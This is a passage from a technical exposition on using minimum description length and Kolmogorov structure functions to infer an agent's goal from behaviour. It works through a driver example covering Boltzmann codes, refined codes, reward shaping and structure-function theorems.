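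In a Boltzmann code, β controls the threshold. Suppose that every wrong exit loses exactly one minute. The Boltzmann code then coincides with an exception code whose error rate depends on β. For a record of 90 correct choices and 10 errors, the lengths are:

| β per minute | Error rate assumed | Length of the 100 choices (bits) | Occurrences needed for a 20-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 200.0 | never pays |
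| 1 | 52% | 121.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 29% | 78.0 | 7 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 62.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 2% | 75.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 144.3 | 2 |
| 20 | below 0.000001% | 288.5 | 1 |

As β approaches 0, all four exits become equally probable, and every choice takes 2 bits whatever the goal. Naming a destination then adds 7 bits without shortening the rest of the code, so the whole record counts as noise. As β grows, the code for a single error becomes so long that almost any rule that predicts the error shortens the total description. In the limit, an error has probability zero and no finite code length, so the goal and the planner's rules must account for every action.

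A β of 3.3 fits the record best, since the assumed error rate then equals the actual one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, fit β this way and measure how much better a goal then predicts behavior than uniform random choice does. In their example, a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the goal of getting the cheese saves 0.28 bits per move. If it always goes toward the cheese, the best β is infinite and the goal saves 1 bit per move, the maximum with two actions.

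Fitting β also removes the effect of the rewards' arbitrary scale. Only the product of β and the reward affects the probabilities, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. With β fixed at 1, describing a mouse that always gets the cheese takes 0.18 bits per move if the rewards are +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, and 0.03 bits if they are +2 and −2. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is the same in both cases, because the best-fitting β adjusts to the scale of the rewards.

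When some errors are worse than others, the threshold for adding a rule in a Boltzmann code depends on the errors' total severity instead of their number. Suppose that, at the junctions with delays of 0, 1, 2 and 10 minutes, the exit a rule predicts takes 0.59 bits, as a best exit normally does. With β at 1 per minute, a 20-bit rule then shortens the description once the errors it covers have delayed the driver by a total of 13.9 minutes. That takes two ten-minute detours or fourteen one-minute detours. The matching exception code requires eight detours of either length.

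These calculations assume that the code can express such rules. If the planner allows only Boltzmann noise, it can't, and the same mistake takes as many bits to encode the fourteenth time as the first. The record can then be shortened only by changing the reward function so that the mistake appears to lose less reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which assuming this kind of noisy rationality led to wrong inferences about rewards when people repeated suboptimal actions.

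### Weighting model bits against error bits

An observer may want a simpler or a more detailed account than the shortest message provides. One way to get it is to minimize

L(model) + λ × L(residual),

with a weight λ other than 1. For the driver with a 10 percent error rate, each occurrence of the gas-station exception is then worth 4.8λ bits. A 20-bit rule needs three occurrences if λ is 2, nine if λ is 1/2, and 22 if λ is 1/5. The earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues to count a goal's length twice has the same effect as halving λ, if the rule belongs to the goal.

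When λ is not 1, the sum is not the length of the message. With λ at 2 and three occurrences, the observer adds 20 bits to the model to save 14.3 bits of residual, so the message gets 5.7 bits longer. The rule looks worthwhile only because each error counts twice, as if the driver had made the whole trip twice with identical results. A λ below 1 can be reasonable when the record contains less evidence than its length suggests. For example, if a faulty tracker logs every turn twice, a λ of 1/2 corrects for the duplication.

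### Describing actions more finely

The observer also decides how much detail of each action to record. Finer detail can reduce the number of occurrences a rule needs when that detail is regular. Suppose the record gives the lane as well as the exit, and every exit has five lanes. If the driver picks lanes at random, every choice takes log₂ 5, or 2.3, more bits, whether it is an error or correct, so the gas-station rule still needs five occurrences. But if she always uses the same lane at gas stations, the rule can name the lane too. It then takes 22.3 bits to state and saves 7.1 bits per occurrence, so four occurrences are enough.

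In Boltzmann codes, a finer description of the options can change their probabilities. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, consider two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Each has probability 1/2. If the observer adds two more routes on the right that are nearly the same as the one already there, the probability of going left drops to 1/4, and its code length rises from 1 bit to 2.

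Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction in an online study. When participants saw one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Of the 37 participants who saw three good routes on the right, 41 percent went left, although the Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent. A code based on that prediction would need about 1.09 bits per person to record which side they took. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to routes that resemble one another, predicted 47.5 percent, and a code based on it would need 0.99 bits.

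Describing a route turn by turn can also change its code length. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes join the same two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann rule for whole routes gives each a probability of 1/3, or 1.58 bits. A rule applied at each turn, based only on the best way onward, gives 1/2 to the route that branches off at once and 1/4 to each of the others, or 1 bit and 2 bits. On the return trip, the branches come in a different order and the probabilities change.

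Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Modeling drivers as choosing among whole routes gave an average log probability of −6.85 per route, against −7.91 for modeling them as choosing turn by turn. If these are natural logarithms, the whole-route code is about 1.5 bits shorter per trip. The models differed much less in how well each model's most probable route matched the actual one, with an overlap of 79 percent of the distance for the whole-route model and 77 percent for the turn-by-turn model.

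*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows how to divide an option without changing its probability. Each option has a weight that multiplies its exponential term, and the parts of a divided option share its weight. If the three routes on the right each have a third of the weight of the single route on the left, the probability of going left is 1/2 again. To assign these weights, the observer must decide in advance which routes are versions of the same option.

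## Crude and refined codes for the parameters of a reward function

The driver's goal took only 7 bits because it was one of 128 destinations. Many reward functions can't be chosen from a list like this. In Ziebart and colleagues' model, the reward of a route depends on weights, for example a weight applied to each mile of highway, and a weight can be any real number. Writing out 3.29583... in full would take infinitely many bits, so a code has to round the weight or avoid stating it. Avoiding it saves a few bits per weight compared with rounding, and far more when different weights produce the same behavior, but the message no longer specifies a single goal.

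### How precisely to state a weight

Suppose again that every wrong exit delays the driver by exactly one minute and that she is Boltzmann-rational. Her behavior then depends on a single weight θ, which is β times the reward she loses per minute. Her error rate is 3e^(−θ)/(1 + 3e^(−θ)), and the weight that best fits 10 errors in 100 choices is 3.296. With that weight, encoding which choices were errors takes 46.9 bits. Recording which wrong exits she took adds 15.8 bits under any code, so the figures below exclude it.

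If θ lies between 0 and 8, stating it as a whole number from 0 to 7 takes 3 bits. The nearest whole number to the best weight is 3, and using it makes the record 0.6 bits longer than the best weight would. Rounding to the nearest tenth instead removes almost all of that 0.6, but stating the weight then takes 6.3 bits, 3.3 more than before, so the total code is longer.

The best precision follows from adding up the two costs. If the permitted values are a distance δ apart on a range of width W, stating one of them takes log₂(W/δ) bits. Close to the best weight, the length of the record grows with the square of the rounding error, which is δ²/12 on average. The expected total cost is therefore about

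log₂(W/δ) + nIδ²/(24 ln 2),

where n is the number of choices and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit to a typical choice worsens as the weight moves away from its best value. The total is smallest when δ = √(12/(nI)). For the driver, I is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so δ is about 1.15, and whole numbers are close to the best choice. Substituting this δ into the formula gives ½ log₂ n plus a constant that doesn't depend on n. With four times as many choices, the best spacing is half as wide and the weight takes one more bit.

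Finer digits are wasted because they only describe chance variation in the driver's choices. If she made another 100 choices, her best-fitting weight would typically move by about 1/√(nI), or 0.33, even though nothing about her had changed. Encoding k weights that each affect behavior in their own way takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits.

### Four codes for the same 100 choices

Grünwald calls two-part MDL "crude" when it has no principle for choosing the code for hypotheses. In one of his examples, the best-fitting error rate for 100 choices must be one of 101 fractions, from 0/100 to 100/100, so a sender can state it in log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits and then encode each choice as if errors occurred independently at that rate. For 10 errors, the second part takes 46.9 bits, and the total is 53.6 bits.

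This code wastes 2.9 bits. A code for independent errors at a rate of 10 percent gives records with exactly 10 errors a combined probability of only 0.132. The other 87 percent of the codeword space belongs to records with different numbers of errors, which the sender would never transmit after announcing 10. The waste is therefore −log₂ 0.132 bits. The driver's 73.5-bit message avoids it because the number of errors is followed by an index into only the arrangements with exactly that many.

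Another way to recover these bits is a Bayesian mixture code. The crude code contains 101 codewords for every record, one for each error rate the sender might state, although the sender only ever uses the shortest. A mixture code combines their shares of the codeword space into one. Its length is

−log₂ Σ w(θ) P(D|θ), summing over all values of θ,

where the prior weights w(θ) add up to 1. If θ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same w. With equal weight on every error rate from 0 to 1, the driver's errors take 50.6 bits.

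A prequential code avoids stating the parameter by estimating it along the way. The sender and receiver both predict each choice from the choices already decoded, so they always agree on the next probability. The length is

−Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | θ̂(x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)), summing over the choices x₁ to xₙ,

where θ̂ is an estimate based on the earlier choices. The observed error rate makes a bad estimate. After two correct turns it is zero, and an error on the third turn would then have no finite codeword. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct turn solves the problem. The probability of an error is then 1/2 on the first turn, and 1/12 after ten correct turns. Multiplying the probabilities for 10 errors and 90 correct turns gives 10! × 90!/101!, whatever order they come in. This is exactly what the mixture with equal weights gives, so the length is again 50.6 bits.

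Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) starts from an impossible ideal. The shortest conceivable code would give every record D the length −log₂ P(D|θ̂(D)), where θ̂(D) is now the parameter that fits the whole record best. The corresponding shares of the codeword space add up to more than 1, which violates the Kraft inequality. Dividing by their sum makes them a probability distribution:

P_NML(D) = P(D|θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′|θ̂(D′)), summing over all possible records D′.

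The logarithm of the sum is the parametric complexity of the model class, COMP. For errors in 100 choices, the sum is

Σ C(100, k) (k/100)^k (1 − k/100)^(100−k), for k from 0 to 100,

with 0⁰ counted as 1. It comes to 13.2, so COMP is 3.7 bits and the record takes 46.9 + 3.7 = 50.6 bits.

| Code | Parameter or COMP (bits) | Record at the stated or best rate (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
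| Crude, with one of 101 error rates | 6.7 | 46.9 | 53.6 |
| Crude, with a whole-number weight | 3.0 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| Mixture, equal weights | – | – | 50.6 |
| Prequential, one imaginary choice of each kind | – | – | 50.6 |
| NML | 3.7 | 46.9 | 50.6 |

The whole-number weight gives the shortest message here, but it makes the messages for some other records longer. If the driver had taken a wrong exit at all 100 junctions, the closest permitted weight would be 0, and the same code would need 44.5 bits. NML would need 3.7 bits, because its excess over the best-fitting parameter is the same for every record. Grünwald gives a short proof, due to Shtarkov, that no code has a smaller worst-case excess. Any other distribution must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does, so its excess on that record is larger.

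### What parametric complexity measures

In Grünwald's counting interpretation, COMP is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in a class. The 13.2 in the driver's case means that 100 choices can distinguish about 13 error rates, even though the class contains infinitely many. For a finite class, the sum inside COMP is exactly the number of distributions minus the sum, over all of them, of the probability that data from that distribution would fit another member better.

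Long records from well-behaved classes with k parameters satisfy an approximation:

COMP ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ,

where I(θ) is the matrix version of the Fisher information. For a single error rate, the integral equals π, and the formula gives 3.65 bits, against an exact value of 3.72. The term with n contains the familiar half a logarithm per parameter. The integral depends on the form of the model and on the range of its parameters.

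Extra parameters raise COMP, so they shorten the total description only if they improve the fit by more bits than they add. Suppose the 100 junctions lie in ten districts of ten, and a richer planner class allows a separate error rate for each district. COMP rises from 3.7 to 22.2 bits. If the driver made one error in each district, the fit stays at 46.9 bits and the total rises from 50.6 to 69.1. If all ten errors happened in one district, the richer class fits perfectly and the total falls to 22.2 bits. A crude code that states a separate error count for each district would need 34.6 bits for the same record.

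Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility, a problem familiar to psychologists. Pitt, Myung and Zhang (2002), in *Toward a Method of Selecting Among Computational Models of Cognition*, note that explaining behavior with computational models depends on robust methods for choosing among them. The usual method is to pick the model that fits best, but Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, object that human and animal data are noisy and that a model can fit well because of properties that have little to do with the process behind the data. Myung, Pitt and colleagues propose MDL as the remedy in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*.

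Grünwald reports an experiment of this kind by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, published in 2000. They compared two laws that relate the physical intensity x of a stimulus, such as a light, to its perceived intensity y. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. They generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67 percent of the trials. The integral term of the complexity of Stevens's law exceeds that of Fechner's by 3.804, or about 5.5 bits if the figure is in natural logarithms. MDL therefore selects Stevens's law only if it fits better by more than that amount.

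The figure of 3.804 depends on the experimenters' decision to let b in Stevens's law vary only between 0 and 3. A wider range would have increased the penalty. An observer who sets the range of a reward weight affects the penalty on a goal in the same way.

### Parameters that behavior cannot reveal

Refined codes save only about 3 bits on the driver's error rate. They save far more when a reward function has parameters that make no difference to behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell described an important family of such parameters in 1999. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

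R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Suppose that Φ is 0 at the airport, where the drive ends. Along any route there, the potential added on reaching a junction cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ at the starting point remains, and it is the same for every route. At each junction, the values of all four exits therefore change by the same amount, so the best exit stays the best and the Boltzmann probabilities do not change either. The cancellation works on any map, so the original and the shaped reward would still agree on the best route if a road closed.

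*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an exact version of this result for agents that maximize reward plus the entropy of their choices. For any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, one can choose a value for each state at each time step almost freely, and exactly one reward function yields the policy with those values. With four actions per state, a quarter of the numbers in the reward function are therefore free.

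For a driver on a map with 100 junctions and four exits at each, a complete reward table has 400 numbers, one for each exit. Her Boltzmann probabilities have only 300 degrees of freedom, because the four probabilities at a junction must add up to 1. The other 100 numbers correspond to the potentials. If the code also states β, one more number is redundant, because her behavior depends only on the product of β and the reward. A crude code with 5 bits per number would use 505 bits on distinctions that no record of her turns could show.

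Redundancy also occurs in much smaller codes. Suppose a code offers 16 settings for β and 16 for the scale of the reward, with each setting twice the one before. Stating both takes 8 bits, but the 256 combinations give only 31 different products, which could be numbered with 5 bits. Or suppose the 128 destinations are 64 pairs of neighboring houses, and both houses in a pair require the same exit at every junction. Naming a house takes 7 bits, one of which gives no information about her turns.

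NML uses no bits to distinguish members of the class that make identical predictions. Its complexity term depends only on the highest probability that any member gives to each record, so adding a duplicate doesn't change it. A mixture code with equal weights also recovers the bit for the neighboring house, because the two houses have weight 1/128 each and together count as one destination with weight 1/64. Neither code identifies which of the two houses she is driving to.

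### The penalty for a class that fits everything

Some classes contain, for every possible record of 100 turns, a member that gives that record probability 1. This is true of a class that combines unrestricted reward functions with a planner that takes the exit with the highest immediate reward, and of a class that combines one fixed reward function with every possible planner. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible records, and each adds 1 to the sum in the NML formula. The sum is therefore 2²⁰⁰, and COMP is 200 bits.

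The flexible class then needs no bits for the fit and 200 for the complexity, as many as a literal list of the driver's turns. Describing her as heading for the airport with occasional errors takes 73.5 bits. The flexible class's description is 126.5 bits longer despite its perfect fit, because the class would have fitted any other drive just as well. With 100 four-way choices, no class can have a complexity penalty above 200 bits, since no record can have a probability above 1.

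The penalty depends only on the range of behavior a class can produce. Unrestricted rewards with a simple planner and unrestricted planners with a simple reward both get 200 bits, so NML gives no reason to prefer one kind of degenerate pair to the other. Parametric complexity helps separate the model from the residual, but not the goal from the planner.

The refined code works only once someone has fixed the classes. An observer could watch the drive and then propose a class with a single member, a planner that takes exactly the 100 exits the driver took. A class with one member has a COMP of zero, and this one fits perfectly, so the record appears to take no bits. Grünwald discusses the same problem with an infinite list of one-member classes, where picking the best fit always selects a distribution that gives the data probability 1. His remedy is to include the bits that state which class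 the sender is using. If the observer would have accepted any of the 2²⁰⁰ one-member classes, naming one takes 200 bits under a uniform code, which restores the full penalty.

For this remedy, the observer must list the classes before the drive. If the observer had listed only two options, "heading for one of 128 destinations" and this exact sequence of turns, naming the sequence would take one bit. Grünwald recommends treating all classes on the list as equally as possible, but that doesn't determine which classes belong on it. He answers the charge that MDL is arbitrary by pointing out that refined MDL prescribes a specific code for each class, however one writes its parameters. This is a good answer for the error rate or the weight on a minute's delay, but a weaker one for planners, because there is no standard list of the ways people fall short of their goals.

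### Naming a single goal

A mixture or NML code can compress a record well without selecting a goal. Suppose the airport and the harbor, as candidate destinations, each predict 90 of the driver's 100 turns but call for different exits at the next junction. A mixture of the two gives each exit a probability of about 46 percent. No driver in the model class behaves that way, because a driver heading for either destination would favor one exit. Grünwald and Roos's *Minimum Description Length Revisited* calls such estimates "improper", meaning that they may lie outside the model class. They can be excellent predictions, but they don't identify the driver's destination.

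An observer can combine the approaches by naming what matters and leaving the rest implicit. Grünwald's general version of refined MDL does this by encoding the choice of model explicitly and using a one-part code for the parameters inside each model. For the driver, the observer would name the destination in 7 bits and use a mixture or NML code for the error rate, giving a message of 73.5 bits, the same as before. Naming the destination takes at most 1 bit more than using a mixture if two destinations fit equally well and the rest fit much worse. The observer again decides what to name. Someone who wants to know how careful the driver is could state her error rate and average over destinations.

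Even crude two-part codes eventually find the right distribution. According to Grünwald, for a wide variety of models it is enough to use the same code for hypotheses at all sample sizes. If one of the hypotheses generates the data and has a finite code length, then with probability 1 the two-part method selects it in every sufficiently large sample. In 1991, Barron and Cover showed how to design codes for which the method also converges quickly.

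For example, suppose a driver is heading for the airport and makes errors at 10 percent of junctions, while a harbor goal would correctly predict 80 percent of her turns. Encoding her turns then takes about 0.41 fewer bits per junction with the airport as the goal than with the harbor. Even if the code needs 50 more bits to name the airport, the savings make up for this after about 122 junctions. The code must stay fixed as the record grows, because an observer who switched to a new code for every record length could always choose one that lists only exact sequences of that length, and would overfit however long the drive.

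Some proponents of MDL used to think that two-part codes inherently give better estimates. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* rejects this after thirty years of results, because the known guarantees for two-part estimators also hold for a broader family. These estimators maximize P(D|θ)v(θ), where v is a "luckiness function" that specifies the data on which the method should do well with small samples. Unlike a prior, v need not express a belief or even add up to a finite total. The review acknowledges that choosing v is often partly subjective. It also considers explicit code lengths quite reasonable for discrete structure, such as which variables a model includes.

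Consistency concerns distributions over behavior, so no amount of data will separate a reward function from its shaped versions, and any choice among them has to come from the code. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* narrows the choice by assuming that the true reward is sparse or has low rank, meaning roughly that most of its entries are zero or that a few patterns generate the whole table. These assumptions are about the reward's form rather than its code length, but a code can easily favor sparse rewards by giving them shorter descriptions.

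*Minimum Description Length Revisited* describes a code for selecting variables in a regression that also suits a reward function. It gives the number of nonzero entries, then their positions. Suppose the driver gets a reward only for taking the one exit that leads into the airport, and discounting makes her prefer shorter routes. Specifying that 1 entry out of 400 is nonzero, and which one, takes 17.3 bits, and its 5-bit value brings the total to 22.3 bits. A shaped version of this reward with all 400 entries nonzero takes about 2,009 bits under the same code and predicts the same turns.

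*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 remark that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. The 22.3-bit table supports this, since it replaces a rule for every junction on the map. The 2,009-bit table represents the same preferences among routes but is ten times as long as the record it explains.

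## The structure function and the best fit at each level of model complexity

Under the minimum description length principle, an observer picks the one model with the shortest total description. The observer may also want to know how well a model of 5, 50 or 500 bits can account for the driver's behavior. Kolmogorov proposed a curve that gives the answer for every model length. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, trace the curve to talks he gave in Tallinn in 1973 and Moscow in 1974. His own written account is a one-paragraph abstract.

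### Two forms of the structure function

In Kolmogorov's version, a model of a data string x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. Describing x then takes two steps. The sender first states the set, using K(S) bits, and then gives the position of x in a list of its members, using log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function is the smallest second part available when the first part has at most α bits:

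h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

A second version adds the bits that state the model:

λ(α) = min [K(S) + log₂|S|], over the same sets.

This λ is a function of α and is unrelated to the weight λ on the residual in an earlier code. For example, h(14) = 60 means that the best model of at most 14 bits leaves a residual of 60 bits, and λ(14) = 74 means that the shortest complete description using a model within that limit takes 74 bits.

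A set can replace a planner that assigns probabilities. If the planner gives the record x probability P(x), the observer can use the set of all records that are at least as probable as x. This set has at most 1/P(x) members, so specifying the record's position in it takes no more than −log₂ P(x) bits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove that for a string of n bits this replacement lengthens the model by at most a constant multiple of log n.

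λ never rises, because every set that meets a limit of α bits also meets a higher one. It cannot fall below K(x), apart from a constant, because a set and a position together make up a program for x. It does reach K(x) in the end, because the set {x} has a single member and takes about K(x) bits to state.

h falls by at least about one bit for every bit added to the limit. An observer can always cut the list of members into 2^s equal pieces and name the piece that contains x. The model then takes s more bits and the position s fewer, so the total hardly changes, and the extra bits in the model describe only noise. λ falls only where additional model bits describe a regularity that saves more than they cost.

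A set whose two-part description is about as short as K(x) is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The set {x} always qualifies, but it treats every accident in the data as part of the model. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set that qualifies, and it lies where λ first reaches K(x). Its complexity is one measure of the string's sophistication. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret models simpler than the minimal sufficient statistic as underfitting and more complex ones as overfitting, because each further bit of model describes noise.

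### Curves for three drivers

K is not computable, so the figures here come from a restricted code. The observer takes the map and the planner as given and allows only the set of all possible records and sets specified by one destination, a number of errors and possibly a few rules. Each driver passes 100 junctions, each with four exits.

If the first driver picks exits at random, no set gives a shorter two-part code than the set of all 2²⁰⁰ records, which takes almost no bits to state. Her h starts at 200 and falls by one bit for each bit added to α, reaching 0 at α = 200, while λ stays at 200. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all records, so her whole record is noise.

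The second driver is heading for the airport and makes ten scattered errors. The table lists some sets that contain her record. Small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

| Set of records | To state the set (bits) | Position in the set (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Airport, at most 50 errors | 7 | 176.2 | 183.2 |
| Airport, at most 16 errors | 10 | 85.7 | 95.7 |
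| Airport, exactly 10 errors | 13.7 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| The same, at the 10 recorded junctions | 57.6 | 15.8 | 73.5 |
| Her exact record | 73.5 | 0 | 73.5 |

The limit of 50 errors is part of the shared code, and the limit of 16 takes 3 bits because it is one of eight powers of two. h drops steeply over the first 14 bits and then falls by one bit for each bit added to the model. λ drops from 200 to 73.5 and stays there. The models in the last two rows overfit, since their additional bits only encode where this driver happened to go wrong.

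The third driver is also heading for the airport, but departs from the quickest route 40 times. She always goes left at gas stations, which accounts for 20 of the departures. A rule about toll plazas accounts for ten more, a rule about schools accounts for six, and the other four follow no rule. Each rule takes 20 bits to state.

| Set of records | To state the set (bits) | Position in the set (bits) | Total (bits) |
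|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, 40 errors | 13.7 | 156.9 | 170.5 |
| With the gas-station rule, 20 errors | 33.7 | 100.6 | 134.2 |
| With the toll-plaza rule too, 10 errors | 53.7 | 59.8 | 113.5 |
| With all three rules, 4 errors | 73.7 | 28.2 | 101.9 |

Here λ falls in steps, and each rule saves less than the one before. The curve does not level off until the model reaches 73.7 bits, compared with 13.7 bits for the driver with scattered errors.

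Putting a weight on the residual is equivalent to choosing a point on such a curve. With a weight of 0.4, the gas-station rule is worth adding and the other two are not. With a weight of 0.6, the toll-plaza rule is worth adding too. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) treats limiting complexity and weighting the residual as two forms of one problem, and replaces K(S) with a computable measure so that researchers can study the curves numerically. However, some points can't be reached with any weight, such as the second driver's 7-bit model, because 3 more bits of model save over 90 bits of residual.

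### The best fit at each level

A short description and a good fit are not obviously the same thing. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure fit by the randomness deficiency of x in S,

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives the list S as input. If nothing singles x out from the other members, the program can do no better than give its position, and the deficiency is close to zero. If x has a special feature that few members share, a program can use the feature to find x with fewer bits, and the deficiency is the number of bits saved.

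Their central theorem is that the smallest deficiency possible with a model of at most α bits equals λ(α) − K(x), up to terms of order log n. A set that attains h(α) also attains this best fit. The third driver's best 13.7-bit model has a total of 170.5 bits. If 101.9 bits is the true complexity of her record, its deficiency in that set is about 68.6 bits. At most about one in 2⁶⁸ of the set's records can have a deficiency that large. Her record is untypical because most drivers with 40 errors do not make half of them at gas stations.

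Vereshchagin and Vitányi's theorem holds for each individual string, with no assumption about where the data came from. Classical guarantees hold only with high probability, and usually for data from a source within the model class.

The converse fails, because a model can fit perfectly and still contain useless information. Suppose we start with the set of records with ten errors on the way to the airport and remove one at random, other than the second driver's. The second driver's record is as typical of the remaining set as before, but the model needs about 60 more bits to identify the missing record. Vereshchagin and Shen give an example of this kind and present a theorem that in every such case some simpler set fits at least as well.

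Searching for short descriptions is also more practical than searching for good fit. A computer can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part description found so far. The length of that description approaches λ(α) from above, although nobody can tell when the search has finished. No such procedure approaches the smallest deficiency, either from above or from below.

The curve hardly changes when the data are recoded in a simple, reversible way. For example, with the map given, an observer who records compass headings gets nearly the same curve as one who records exits. Up to logarithmic terms, h(α) is also the smallest total code length that any predictor of at most α bits can achieve when predicting each symbol from the earlier ones.

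These theorems are informative about long records and elaborate models, but their logarithmic terms limit their use for short records. For a record of 200 bits, log₂ n is 7.6, which is more than the 7 bits needed to specify the airport.

### Every permitted shape occurs

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that λ can take essentially any shape. For any curve that starts no higher than n, never rises and ends at k, some string of about n bits, with complexity about k, has a λ that follows the curve. The margin of error is logarithmic in n, plus the number of bits needed to describe the curve.

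The proof in Vereshchagin and Shen constructs such a string by elimination. For each complexity level, it lists all the sets small enough to put their members below the chosen curve. Together these sets are too few and too small to cover every string of length n, so the proof takes the first string outside them all. No model can put that string below the curve, and a further argument shows that some models come close to the curve.

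The string's complexity stays near k because the string can be computed from the number of halting programs of at most k bits, and stating that number takes about k bits. Given the number, we can run every program of at most k bits until that many have halted, and then we know the list of sets is complete.

The most extreme curve stays at n until α is nearly K(x), and then drops. A string with this curve is called antistochastic. If a driver's 200,000-bit record were antistochastic and its shortest program were 70,000 bits long, her behavior would have plenty of regularity, but no model much shorter than 70,000 bits would capture any of it or shorten the description.

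### Why ordinary behavior has a flat curve

The third driver's curve comes down in steps because the description of a set must include each rule the set uses. If the description can omit both the rules and the destination, the observer can use the set of all records that match *some* destination and *some* three 20-bit rules with exactly four errors. Describing this set takes 6.7 bits for the number of errors, plus a small constant. The set has at most 2⁶⁷ times as many members as before, so a position in it takes at most 95.2 bits. The total is still 101.9 bits, but λ now reaches it at a very low model complexity because the airport and all three rules have moved into the residual.

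The same thing happens with nearly any record. Suppose that the shortest program for a record has k bits and finishes within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The record then belongs to the set of all records that programs of at most k bits print within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. We can describe this set with only k, the step limit and a fixed routine that runs the programs. The set has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, so giving the record's position in it takes at most k + 1 bits, and the total description length is close to K(x). This model contains no information about where the driver was going, only that her record has a program of at most k bits that finishes within 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

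Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, states the general result in terms of the halting problem, the problem of determining which programs eventually stop. No program can solve it for all programs. Let H be the infinite sequence of bits that records the correct answers. The information that H gives about x is

I(x; H) = K(x) − K(x|H),

the number of bits that access to H would save in describing x. If this is small, x has a "flat" structure function. h itself still slopes down, but λ reaches K(x) almost immediately and then stays level.

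The argument starts from the list of all strings with complexity at most k = K(x), in the order in which a computer finds them. The full list would be an ideal simple model, but a program that prints it cannot determine when it is complete, because another program might still halt and add a string. Epstein therefore uses a part of the list that a program can finish printing.

1. Suppose that the list has 13 members, or 1101 in binary, and that x is number 9, or 1001, counting from 0.
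2. The two numbers share the first digit, 1. At the next digit, the total has a 1 and the position of x has a 0.
3. Every number that begins with 10, from 8 to 11, is therefore smaller than 13, so the list certainly has members at all four positions.
4. A program that contains k and the shared digit can run until it has found number 11, print those four members and stop. It doesn't need to know the total.

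If the shared beginning has m digits, stating the set takes about m bits and stating the position takes about k − m bits, apart from logarithmic terms. The sum is close to K(x), so the set is nearly a sufficient statistic. The set's complexity is small if m is small.

The halting sequence H limits m, which can exceed I(x; H) only by logarithmic terms. Anyone with H and k can compute the total, which contains the digits it shares with x's position. Knowing those digits shortens the description of x by about m bits. Epstein credits this bound to *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi.

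### How the two theorems fit together

The every-shape theorem is about which strings exist, and Epstein's theorem is about strings with little information about halting. The strings constructed in the every-shape theorem have a lot of this information, because a program given H and a description of the desired curve can carry out the elimination and find the string. If the string has a complexity of 70,000 bits and the curve takes 100 bits to describe, roughly 69,900 of the 70,000 bits are information about which programs halt.

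Such strings exist for every permitted curve, but a random process is very unlikely to produce one. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that, for any fixed string u, a randomized program produces an output sharing d bits of information with u with probability at most about 2^(−d). Applied to halting information, this bounds how often complicated curves occur. The probability that an n-bit output has no well-fitting model of α bits is at most 2^(−α) times a power of n. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call strings whose curves settle late "common", while Gács and colleagues call the extreme cases rare.

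Epstein goes further and concludes that they do not occur in nature at all. He relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which roughly rules out finding, at an easily specified place in the physical world, a string that shares much information with a sequence that has a short mathematical definition. Conclusions about a driver require only the weaker assumption that a randomized program of modest length could in principle simulate her and her surroundings. Under that assumption, her record almost certainly has a flat curve if the observer allows every finite set as a model.

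Even when the curve is not flat, its minimal sufficient statistic may be useless as an explanation. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine someone who digitizes an old recording and hopes that the minimal sufficient statistic is the original sound without the scratches. They show that where the curve drops sharply, the best models contain the same information as the first digits of a number that encodes which programs halt, so two different recordings could yield the same "explanation". But *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that a minimal sufficient statistic can also carry substantial information unrelated to halting.

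### Restricting the models

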